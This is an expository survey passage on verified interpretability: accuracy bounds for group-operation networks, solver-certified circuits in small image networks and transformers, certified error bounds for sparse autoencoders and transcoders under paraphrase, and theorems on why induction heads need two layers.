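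Wu and colleagues connect the two rival accounts with a lemma. If a function on the group is a combination of the matrix entries of one irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and is constant on the cosets of a subgroup, as Stander and colleagues observed, then it has the form $a^\top\rho(g)\,b$, where $b$ belongs to a permuted set. Neither property implies the other. The trace in the standard representation is a combination of matrix entries but isn't constant on cosets, and a function that is constant on cosets can combine matrix entries from several representations.

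The new account also explains an unexpected result in Chughtai and colleagues' paper. They had expected networks to learn representations of equal dimension about equally often, but their networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, formed by multiplying each standard matrix by its permutation's sign. The smallest permuted set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Wu and colleagues report that the sizes of these sets also match the ranking of the remaining representations of $S_5$ by how often networks learn them.

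### From the circuit to an accuracy bound

To turn the explanation into a bound, Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier, a program that receives the trained weights and a description of the supposed circuits. The description gives each neuron's representation and its vectors. The verifier then works as follows:

1. It checks that the representation really permutes the vectors, that $a$ is the same throughout each circuit and that the terms have equal weight.
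2. It builds an idealized network that follows the formula exactly.
3. It runs the idealized network on one input to find the margin $M$ by which the right answer wins. Because the network is bi-equivariant, this margin applies to every input.
4. For each input, it bounds how far the logits of the trained network can differ from those of the idealized one.
5. It counts the inputs for which this difference is too small to change the answer.

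Let $f$ be the trained network's logits and $\tilde f$ the idealized network's. For any wrong answer $z$,

$$f(xy)-f(z)\ \ge\ M-\big[\tilde f(xy)-f(xy)\big]-\max_{z'}\big|f(z')-\tilde f(z')\big|.$$

Suppose the idealized network's margin is 10, it overstates the right answer's logit by 2, and no logit differs by more than 5 between the two networks. The right answer must then win by at least 3 in the trained network, so the verifier counts that input as correct.

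The fourth step must take less work than computing all 120 logits, or the proof would save nothing over brute force. The verifier computes the hidden activations of both networks and the trained network's logit for the right answer. For the other logits, it uses an inequality that bounds every difference at once from the lengths of the activation and weight vectors. The verifier still visits all 14,400 inputs, unlike the shortest Max-of-K proofs, which handle many inputs together, but it saves work by not computing a logit for every possible answer. Its work grows with the square of the group's size, whereas brute force grows with the cube.

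As in the Max-of-K proofs, a false description can only lower the bound. Wu and colleagues could therefore generate descriptions by running an unreliable clustering procedure several times for each network, then keep the one with the highest bound. The verifier's running time does not include this search.

The experiment covered 100 networks trained on $S_5$. Brute force took 2.20 seconds per network and confirmed an average accuracy of 100%. The verifier took 0.75 seconds per network and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. Its average bound was only 50.4%, because the bounds fell into two groups, one near 100% and the other at 0%. A verifier based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network.

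### The networks without a bound

Wu and colleagues found two common departures from the formula in the networks with poor bounds. In some networks, the vector $a$ varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. Other networks lacked neurons for some of the pairs $(b,b')$. They speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as networks that add modulo $p$ approximate an integral. Either departure breaks the substitution that makes the circuit bi-equivariant, so a single run no longer gives the margin for every input.

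Of the 100 networks, 55 had neither fault, and their average bound was 91.7%. The other 45 contributed almost nothing to the overall average. The 91.7% figure somewhat overstates how well the verifier works, since the researchers identified the faults by studying networks on which it had failed. However, they defined the faults by the structure of the weights, not by the bound.

The account covers other groups less well. One or both faults appeared in 48% of networks trained on $S_4$, the permutations of four objects, and in 78% of those trained on $A_5$, the 60 even permutations of five. All the $S_5$ networks had the properties that Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. had reported, so these earlier descriptions were true of more networks, though less complete.

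Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gaps in their understanding by trying and failing to prove good bounds. Average accuracy alone would not have revealed these gaps, because the networks the formula failed to describe also answered correctly. The attempted proof narrowed their claim, much as Lakatos's counterexamples narrowed Euler's claim.

### What a missing bound says about an explanation

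A high bound is good evidence for the new account, no matter who wrote the verifier, because anyone can check that it never overstates accuracy. A bound of zero is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be false, or true but incomplete, or the prover may have used it badly.

Independent reasons suggest that the coset account is incomplete. It requires a neuron to give different numbers to different places, but sets no minimum difference between them. If two of the five numbers were 2 and 1.99, the account would still hold, but the margin would shrink to 0.01 and small errors elsewhere could change the answer. The account also leaves most of the output weights unspecified and omits the bias, a fixed amount that the network adds to each logit. Wu and colleagues proved that a coset network answers every input correctly under several further conditions, but the trained networks did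 not closely satisfy them.

The coset account may still support a bound better than zero. The coset verifier averages the input weights over each coset and then assumes the worst about whatever the account leaves open. The resulting idealized networks had positive margins, but the bound on their distance from the trained networks was much larger than those margins. Wu and colleagues also trained networks without a bias to try to make the comparison fair, but this made no difference. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that a bound of zero doesn't reflect what the coset account gets right. They conclude that a poor bound is not strong evidence against an explanation.

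The comparison is even less informative about matrix multiplication. Wu and colleagues report results for brute force, cosets and permuted vectors, but not for a separate verifier based on Chughtai and colleagues' account. That account treats the ReLU step as a black box, so a proof based on it would have little to use in place of running the layer on every input.

Wu and colleagues also wrote the proofs for the explanation they were arguing against. Because the verifier is sound, they could not overstate the bound for their own explanation, but nothing in the method ensures that they tried equally hard to prove a strong bound for the coset explanation. The comparison would be fairer if each explanation's advocates, or an outside team, wrote its verifier. A single coset bound well above zero, proved by anyone, would overturn the result.

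Experiments had not settled the dispute either. Stander and colleagues had tested their coset account with interventions such as swapping the left and right inputs' weights, reversing signs and replacing ReLU. Wu and colleagues repeated these on networks that add modulo 53, which have no useful exact cosets because 53 is prime. Every intervention still changed the loss in the same direction as in the original tests. For example, replacing ReLU with absolute value reduced the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results did little to support it over rival accounts.

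This control is less decisive if McCracken and colleagues are right that networks adding modulo a prime use approximate cosets. They treat exact cosets as a special case of approximate ones, so the two kinds of network might respond alike because their mechanisms are related.

The lemma did more than the accuracy bounds to reconcile the rival explanations. Wu and colleagues found the permuted vectors by inspecting weights, and the lemma showed how the two earlier observations fit together. The bounds then established that, in about half of the $S_5$ networks, the combined description is accurate enough to guarantee that nearly all the network's answers are correct.

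### What researchers accept now

Stander and colleagues thanked Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of causing offence. This suggests that the disagreement was friendly, but not that either side changed its mind. Wu and colleagues became more cautious about their own claim. In their 2024 abstract, they wrote that their new description "unifies" the earlier explanations. In the version published at a conference in 2025, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, they called it "a step towards unifying" them.

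Later papers differ on whether the dispute is over. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two approaches. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) cites Wu and colleagues together with Stander and colleagues for the work on permutations. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) mentions the findings about representations and cosets in turn without choosing between them. As late as November 2026, *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* presented the two original accounts as a reminder that experts can disagree about what a model has learned.

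A theorem about training supports part of the combined account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, trained on every pair of elements in a finite group. They proved that, from almost any random starting point, each neuron ends up using a single irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, if different). The three matrices describing the neuron's weights each reduce to a column multiplied by a row, and the output matrix is proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had observed the same pattern in ReLU networks trained on $S_5$.

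The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, weight vectors of fixed length and an approximation to the loss that is accurate only while the logits are small. It also doesn't explain the cosets, since the theorem doesn't require a neuron's vectors to belong to a permuted set. He and colleagues proved that the whole network reaches perfect accuracy for groups in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, but they rely on experiments for other groups.

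The networks in the two studies may also differ in which representations they learn. In wide squaring networks trained on $S_4$, higher-dimensional representations took up a larger share of the neurons. He and colleagues attribute this to those representations being larger at random initialization. Chughtai and colleagues' ReLU networks trained on $S_5$ most often learned the one-dimensional sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation, and none of the 50 learned the six-dimensional one. Although one study measured shares of neurons and the other counted networks, the contrast is a reason not to assume that the theorem predicts which representations a ReLU network will learn.

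## Solver certificates for circuits and replacement networks

Wu and colleagues wrote a separate verifier for each explanation they compared, but general-purpose verification software can check any circuit written as a network. Researchers have mostly used such software to prove that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer. In 2026, three papers applied similar methods to circuits and to the replacement networks that researchers study in place of parts of a language model.

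### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of unacceptable outputs, and tries to prove that no allowed input produces one. The input set is usually continuous, such as all images whose pixels each differ from a given image's by at most 0.01, so testing inputs one at a time cannot cover it.

One approach is to enclose every output that the network can reach. The simplest version, *interval propagation*, replaces each number in the calculation with a range. Take a network with an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two neurons:

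$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2 .$$

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives the bounds $0 \le y \le 2$. The actual output is $y=|x|$, which never exceeds 1. The bounds are sound because they contain every reachable output, but they are too loose to prove a true claim such as "$y$ is always below 1.5". They are loose because interval propagation ignores how the neurons depend on each other, and here both neurons can reach 1 but never for the same $x$.

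The excess grows with depth. Suppose a second layer feeds $2y-1$ into two neurons of the same kind. Its true output again lies between 0 and 1, but interval propagation starts from an input range of −1 to 3 and computes an output range of 0 to 4. The computed range is 0 to 8 after a third such layer and 0 to 1,024 after a tenth.

Verifiers can tighten the enclosure by splitting the input range. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, then $h_1$ is zero and $y$ is between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same result, which proves the exact range. But each neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, and exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

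Another remedy is to keep track of $x$. On this range, $h_1$ is within $\frac14$ of $\frac x2+\frac14$, and $h_2$ is within $\frac14$ of $-\frac x2+\frac14$. In the sum, $x$ cancels and leaves $\frac12\pm\frac12$, which is exactly 0 to 1. Verifiers generalise this idea with *zonotopes*, sets that consist of a centre plus adjustable amounts of several fixed directions. Intervals are sometimes tighter than zonotopes. If the output were $h_1-h_2$, intervals would give the true range of −1 to 1, whereas the zonotope would give −1.5 to 1.5.

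A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. It may return no answer simply because the enclosure was too loose or time ran out.

### Circuits that agree with a network over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, to find circuits in small image networks. To run a circuit alone, they hold every component outside it at a constant value, which was zero in the main tests. Let $f_G$ be the network's output and $f_C$ the circuit's. The circuit is *input-robust* if

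$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every input } z \text{ in the region.}$$

A verifier normally examines one network, so Hadad and colleagues joined the circuit and the full network into a larger network with a shared input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the circuit's outputs and the full network's outputs.

Their main algorithm starts with the whole network and considers each component once, from the last layers to the first. It removes a component if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the condition. They ran it on at least 100 batches of three images for each of four networks. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with an ordinary test, which checked the condition only on the three images. The table gives average circuit sizes, the share of the ordinarily tested circuits that were robust over the whole region, and the average time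 to find a certified circuit.

| Network's task | Components | Size, ordinary test | Size, certified | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

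The ordinary test took less than a third of a second on average. Most of the circuits it found matched the network on three images but not on nearly identical ones, and adding one to three components usually repaired them. The ordinary test did not include altered images, so the comparison does not show whether a quick search for alterations that break the match would have worked nearly as well as a proof.

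The results also depend on what counts as agreement. In the three classification tasks, Hadad and colleagues compared only the logit of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 for digits. A circuit can meet this criterion and still predict another class, because the other logits can differ by any amount. When they required the correct class to keep half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary circuits for digits were robust.

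Certifying a circuit over a larger region is more demanding, and the circuit becomes less useful as an explanation because it keeps more of the network. When the limit on pixel changes rose from 0.01 to 0.05, certified circuits for digits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For aircraft taxiing, raising the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 left 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit.

### Patching within a range

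Setting the components outside a circuit to zero may give them values the network never produces, so Hadad and colleagues defined a second guarantee. A circuit is *patching-robust* if its output on a given image stays within $\delta$ of the network's whenever the components outside it take the activations they would have on any image in a surrounding region. The verifier again examines two joined copies, but each has its own input, and one supplies the activations for the other's components outside the circuit.

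Circuits that passed with zeros or averages often failed this test. For digits, 58% of the circuits found with zeros and 56% of those found with averages were patching-robust. For everyday objects, the shares were 46% and 33%, excluding the 31% of cases in which the verifier timed out.

This guarantee is weak because the region contains only slight alterations of the same image. If the region's radius were zero, components outside the circuit would keep their normal activations, and every circuit would pass, including one with no components. Smaller radii also gave smaller circuits in the experiments on digits, where certified circuits averaged 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 and 23.2 at 0.05. In a test that combined both guarantees, the algorithm once returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results. Causal scrubbing is a harder test because it uses activations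 from unrelated inputs, but it checks only a sample of them.

### Proving that a circuit is minimal

Smaller circuits are usually easier to interpret, so Hadad and colleagues also sought proofs that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary. They distinguish four degrees of minimality for a circuit that passes the chosen test:

- *quasi-minimal*: there is at least one component whose removal makes it fail;
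- *locally minimal*: removing any single component makes it fail;
- *subset-minimal*: removing any group of components makes it fail;
- *cardinally minimal*: no circuit with fewer components passes.

One of their examples shows why removing components one at a time is not enough to establish subset-minimality. A network adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $x$, so it outputs $x$. For positive $x$, removing any one of the three changes the output, so the whole network is locally minimal. But removing both ReLU terms leaves the output unchanged, so the network isn't subset-minimal.

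Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of checks that grows logarithmically with the number of components. Repeating the one-at-a-time algorithm until no removal succeeds gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks may grow with the square of the number of components. A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if the test is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. To see why, suppose the algorithm returned a circuit $C$ although a smaller circuit $C'$ inside it also passes. Some component $c$ is in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the algorithm tested removing $c$, the remaining circuit still contained $C'$, so it would have passed by monotonicity, and the algorithm would have removed $c$.

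Hadad and colleagues prove that the combination of both guarantees is monotonic under two conditions. First, the region used for patching must contain the region of inputs, which is easy to arrange. Second, components must be able to reach together any activations they can reach separately. Ordinary networks tend to violate the second condition because their neurons share inputs, so it is doubtful that the theorem applies to trained networks. For example, two neurons that both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ can each output 0 or 1, but one can't output 0 while the other outputs 1.

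For cardinal minimality, Hadad and colleagues look for *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal from the full network makes it fail the test. If the test is monotonic, every passing circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. Suppose the blocking sets found so far are {1, 2}, {2, 4} and {3}. No single component belongs to all three, so every passing circuit has at least two components. In tests on 50 images of digits, they searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some circuits from the one-at-a-time algorithm matched the resulting lower bound in size, so no smaller circuit could pass if the test was monotonic.

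### Transformer circuits and symbolic programs

Transformers are harder to verify than these image networks because attention multiplies varying quantities together and layer normalisation divides by a varying quantity. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, checks claims about transformer circuits with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. To test whether a circuit follows a proposed rule, a researcher uses the solver to search a chosen domain for an input on which the circuit and the rule disagree. If the solver proves that there is none, the circuit follows the rule on every input in that domain.

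In *direct verification*, the solver works on the circuit itself. Somani trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters to choose the closing quotation mark or bracket that matches an opening one. The two circuits had three and six connections, and each task had 128 possible inputs. The solver proved four properties:

- The circuit always makes the same choice as a short reference program.
- Changes to the input that are irrelevant to the task never alter the choice.
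- Each connection matters for at least one input.
- Changing every number in the final residual stream by up to 0.01 never alters the choice.

Running all 128 inputs would prove that the circuit matches the program, as Somani points out. The solver is more useful for the last property, which covers infinitely many internal states. But if only the unembedding follows the residual stream, simple arithmetic is enough to check that property. Let $m$ be the correct token's lead over the other candidate, and let $u$ and $v$ be the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens. Changing each entry of the residual stream by at most $\epsilon$ can reduce the lead by at most $\epsilon\sum_i|u_i-v_i|$. If $m$ is 0.6 and the sum is 30, the correct token stays ahead for any $\epsilon$ below 0.02.

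The proof method is less reliable when the model applies normalisation before the unembedding. One retrained version of the small model used a substitute for layer normalisation that was easier to encode. On that version, the verifier could not decide half the inputs for each task, although it found no actual failure. A version without normalisation passed on every input.

*Surrogate verification* is for circuits that are too difficult to encode. Somani took circuits from the work on weight-sparse transformers, trained a small ReLU network (the surrogate) to imitate each one, and used the solver to compare the surrogate with a proposed program. For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that the program and the surrogate agreed throughout the domain. For a quotation circuit, the program had agreed with every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-token counterexample,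 a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The program output a double quotation mark, while the circuit and its surrogate output a single one. The counterexample rules out the restricted family of programs that Somani had searched, but not every possible program.

A proof about a surrogate program applies to the original circuit only on inputs where the two agree. If someone has checked that they agree on every input in the domain, the program describes the circuit's outputs on that domain, but it may not describe the steps the circuit takes to compute them.

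### A GPT-2-sized circuit built for verification

Somani also tried to find exact circuits in a model the size of GPT-2 small. A quotation circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. A bracket circuit was right on all 512, but only because it kept 340 connections and all 144 attention heads. The two tasks require nearly the same algorithm, so the difference in size probably reflects how this model distributes the computation.

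After these attempts, Somani modified the model to make verification easier. The modified model has no layer normalisation, and two of its attention heads use a short program to select which tokens to read from. Further training adjusted only the matrices that determine what those heads copy and write. The final quotation circuit has three connections, running from the embedding through the first MLP layer and one of the programmed heads to the logits.

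For each prompt, the program fixes the attention pattern and exact arithmetic determines the sign of every neuron's input, so the circuit reduces to a calculation with fractions. The verifier confirmed all four properties for 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Removing any of the three connections changed the answer on the 640 prompts with one type of quotation mark. The smallest safe change to the residual stream was 0.01515.

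These proofs concern the modified model, and Somani explicitly does not claim that the original heads carried out the program. An ablation suggests those heads were not essential. Before the programs were installed, the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with both heads removed, so another route already handled most of the task. That route remains in the modified model alongside the verified circuit.

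### Replacement networks under paraphrase

None of this work checks the tools that researchers most often use on language models. A *transcoder* is a wide network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, with only a few features active at a time. Researchers interpret features from transcoders and sparse autoencoders as though they belonged to the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (September 2026) asked how far such networks can depart from the model when a sentence is reworded.

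They examined sparse autoencoders for five language models (GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model) and transcoders for all except Qwen. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word with many meanings in each, and paraphrased the text before it. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, while a major one was a complete rewording by a language model. They recorded the activations at the chosen word for all the paraphrases and found the smallest box containing them, with a separate range for each dimension. They then searched the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from the original ones.

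Their measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If $s$ of the 20 features persist, the index equals $s/(40-s)$. Averaged over layers, the index for minor paraphrases ranged from 0.37 for GPT-2's autoencoders to 0.79 for its transcoders, or roughly 11 to 18 shared features. For major paraphrases it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 shared features.

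These figures describe the worst points in the boxes, which may not correspond to any sentence. If two paraphrases produce the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (1, 0), which neither produces. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so a box has vastly more corners than there are paraphrases. The paper's leading example, a request about culturing a laboratory sample, has the same weakness. In that request, "somebody" can replace "someone". All four biological features dropped out of the top eight at the worst point in the box, but a search algorithm found that point, and the sentence with "somebody" may not produce it.

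### The certified gap

Stable features are not enough, as Ladner and Althoff note, because a replacement network that always activated the same features would have perfect overlap while revealing nothing about the model. They therefore also bound its error. For an autoencoder at layer $k$, they seek the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\|h-\mathrm{SAE}_k(h)\|_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in the box,}$$

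where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest error in any dimension. For a transcoder, they bound the difference between its output and the MLP layer's. A search for bad points shows that $\delta$ must be at least a certain size, and a zonotope verifier proves that it need not exceed a larger one. Checking one sentence at one layer typically took 1.4 minutes on a laptop. Ladner and Althoff checked in Lean the steps they had added to the verifier, but the proof also relies on the existing verification software being sound.

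For GPT-2's first-layer autoencoder, the certified error was below 1 for a typical sentence, about as much as the perturbations changed the model's own activations. The error was generally larger for transcoders and rose in later layers, which Ladner and Althoff consider arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation. The errors found by searching also rose, so loose enclosures do not fully explain the increase. But it may partly reflect the scale of the activations. In the GPT-2-sized model that Somani modified, the standard deviation of the activations grew about tenfold from the early layers to the output, and an error of fixed relative size would grow with it.

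The autoencoder's activation function was a bigger obstacle than the size of its dictionary. The first-layer autoencoder of Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 features, and its typical error under minor paraphrases was between 0.055 and 0.225. The bounds were much looser for autoencoders whose features switch on abruptly or compete for a fixed number of places, because these activation functions are hard to enclose.

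### Training for a tighter bound

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set enclosing its possible errors. This lowered the certified bound on the paraphrase boxes by about 90%, to a median of roughly 50. On unaltered sentences, the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, and reconstruction became somewhat less accurate.

The improvement depends on the size of the box. In a separate test, every dimension could vary by the same amount, and the median certified errors were as follows.

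| Allowed change | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the smallest changes, retraining nearly tripled the bound, probably because the new autoencoder reconstructs even unaltered activations less accurately. At 0.5 both bounds are too large to be useful. The paraphrase boxes have a median radius of 0.69 in their widest dimension, but most dimensions are probably much narrower, which would explain why their bounds are so much lower.

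Retraining did little to keep the features themselves stable. Only two or three of the top 20 provably stayed there throughout a paraphrase box. The proof computes a range for each feature and counts how many others could reach its minimum. Suppose the top two features are A, which ranges from 5 to 7, and B, which ranges from 3 to 6, while C ranges from 1 to 4. Only B can reach A's minimum of 5, so A certainly stays in the top two. Both A and C can exceed B's minimum of 3, so B may drop out. Like interval propagation, this method treats the ranges as independent. If C is high only when B is also high, B always stays in the top two, but the method can't prove it.

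Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number mainly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases. In those cases the model's internal state has changed enough to affect its output, so a faithful replacement network should often show different features. Requiring features to persist is therefore reasonable only where the model itself is stable.

Each guarantee also covers only one layer. To extend the guarantees to the whole model, a verifier would have to show that every activation leaving one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box. The current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

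### What the certificates establish

A certificate of agreement does not show that a circuit is the only one that fits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the methods behind the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues and the circuits of Hadad and colleagues certify the behaviour of a model or a circuit, but don't supply a unique correct circuit against which to judge others. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a statistically smoothed search selects the same components after limited edits to its dataset, though those components can still be the wrong ones.

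The certificates also do not cover the names that people give to components. Swapping the labels "mold growth" and "cultural practices" in a feature dictionary would not change any bound that Ladner and Althoff computed. Hadad and colleagues suggest that one extra filter in a certified circuit may help to stabilise the network's response to a disturbed part of a bird photograph, but they base this on inspecting the filter's activations, and the verifier did not check it. Somani comes closest to certifying a human-readable explanation, because the solver checks the output of a program that people can read.

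None of the three main papers reports that anyone withdrew or narrowed a published claim because of a certificate. The closest case is the quotation program in the surrogate experiment, which matched all the available examples before the solver refuted it. But the program was Somani's own proposal, and its refutation did not contradict the claims about the circuit in the work on weight-sparse transformers. The fragile circuits that Hadad and colleagues exposed were also ones they had generated themselves for comparison.

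Ladner and Althoff challenge replacement networks that other researchers had published and used. Their evidence that the errors are large comes from the search for bad points, since a certified upper bound can only show that an error is no larger than some amount. They use the verifier mainly in the constructive part of the paper, to show what retraining can guarantee.

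## Theorems about simplified transformers

Each solver certificate covered one trained network, but researchers have also proved several more general theorems about whole architectures. These theorems concern three claims that first came from experiments: that induction heads need two layers, that models learn from examples in a prompt by gradient descent, and that some computations require several attention heads.

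### Why induction heads need an earlier layer

If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is "Mrs", an induction head attends to "Dursley" and raises its logit. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in a two-layer attention-only transformer but not in one-layer models. They explained that the head has to give "Dursley" a high score because the token before it was "Mrs". A first-layer head can't do this because it computes each score only from the current token and the token it is scoring. For a head in a later layer, an earlier head can supply the missing information by copying each token into the residual stream at the next position.

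In the two-layer model they examined, the induction heads relied substantially on only one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. The induction heads also continued repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured how much better each of 34 transformers predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th over the course of training. In models with at least two layers, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their advantage stayed small.

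One-layer models might have failed for some other reason, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. A position's *key* is the vector that a head compares with the current token to compute the score. They let each head mix the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

$$k'_j=s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $s$ between 0 and 1. A single layer can then score "Dursley" by the token before it, and one-layer models with this change did develop the advantage. In small attention-only models, almost all of the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the induction heads. For their largest models they had no ablations, and the evidence that induction heads account for most of the advantage was mainly correlational.

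Other researchers soon treated the need for two layers as established. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2023) cites Olsson and colleagues for this claim, although they had given only the informal argument and the experiments.

The informal argument has a gap because it rules out only one mechanism. A very wide one-layer transformer could attend equally to all positions and copy each token into a separate part of the residual stream. A powerful enough output stage could then search this copy for the repeated pattern. A correct theorem therefore has to account for the size of the network.

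### The lower bound for one layer

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer that always finds the token that followed the latest earlier occurrence of the current one. If the transformer has $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision, then $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text, $n$.

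The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has $k$ bits, $f_1,\dots,f_k$, and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must work out $f_{i^*}$ from it. She doesn't know $i^*$, so her message needs at least $k$ bits. If it had fewer, two different strings of bits would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them when $i^*$ is a position where they differ.

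Alice and Bob can write their information as a single text,

$$e_1\,f_1\,e_2\,f_2\,\dots\,e_k\,f_k\;?$$

where $e_i$ is a question mark if $i=i^*$ and 0 otherwise. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 2, the text is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". The token after the earlier question mark is 0, which is the bit Bob needs, so a transformer that solves the induction task gives him the answer.

Neither of them has the whole text, but they can still compute the output together. At the last position, each head outputs a weighted average in which every term depends on only one earlier token and its position. Alice can add up the terms for her tokens and send Bob their average and their total weight. Bob adds his own terms and obtains the head's output. For all heads together, this takes $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$. Since Alice must send at least $k=(n-1)/2$ bits,

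$$hmp\ \ge\ \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and a precision that grows with the logarithm of $n$, the number of tokens in the text. A size proportional to $\log_2 n$, which is about 20 for a text of a million tokens, is therefore enough for two layers, while one layer needs a size proportional to $n$.

The theorem is more general than the informal argument. It allows the keys to be any function of a token and its position, and allows any calculation after the attention layer, so adding an MLP there does not help. But the proof requires each key to depend on a single token and its position, a restriction that Olsson and colleagues' experiment removed by introducing mixed keys. With mixed keys, the term for $f_i$ also depends on $e_i$, which only Bob knows, so Alice can't add up her terms alone.

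At ordinary sizes, however, the bound is too weak to explain the experiments. Olsson and colleagues used texts of 512 tokens, for which Alice must send about 255 bits. A layer with 12 heads of 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has $hmp=12{,}288$, far above the minimum, so the theorem does not settle whether some one-layer transformer of that size could do the task. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues, who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on a version of the task but could train two-layer ones.

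The theorem changed how researchers state the claim, but not whether they believed it. A large enough one-layer transformer can represent the task, so the accurate claim is that one layer cannot do so *efficiently*, as *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) puts it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, also includes the size condition when it explains why its induction heads have more than one layer.

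*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer network with one head per layer and no MLP layers is enough for the basic task. *What One Cannot, Two Can* extends the two-layer result to patterns that depend on any fixed number of preceding tokens, for which earlier work had used three layers.

### Whether training finds the circuit

None of these theorems shows that training produces an induction head. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024), Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer finds an induction head when the texts are generated by Markov chains, in which each token depends directly only on the one before it. *Gradient descent*, the basis of most neural network training, repeatedly changes the weights by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

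In their proof, the first layer learns to attend to the positions that carry the most information about the current token. In a Markov chain, the previous position carries the most. For example, if a chain with two states keeps its state 90% of the time, neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.8 and tokens two apart only 0.64. Training therefore strengthens attention to the previous token most, which supplies the record that the second layer needs.

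The premise that real text resembles the Markov chains is weak. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) objects that such studies fix the relationship between positions, whereas in natural language it changes with context. Its experiments used texts in which the distance to the relevant token varied. The trained transformers learned to infer the right distance from the text and copy the token at that distance, so a head that always looks one token back is only a special case.

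Experiments on small networks give more direct evidence about what training produces. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes two-layer transformers whose error dropped suddenly as induction heads formed. After training, the researchers removed the first layer's direct contribution to the output but kept its effect on the second layer, and accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The direct contribution had mattered more earlier in training, so the network had first reduced its error in another way.

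### One step of gradient descent in one layer

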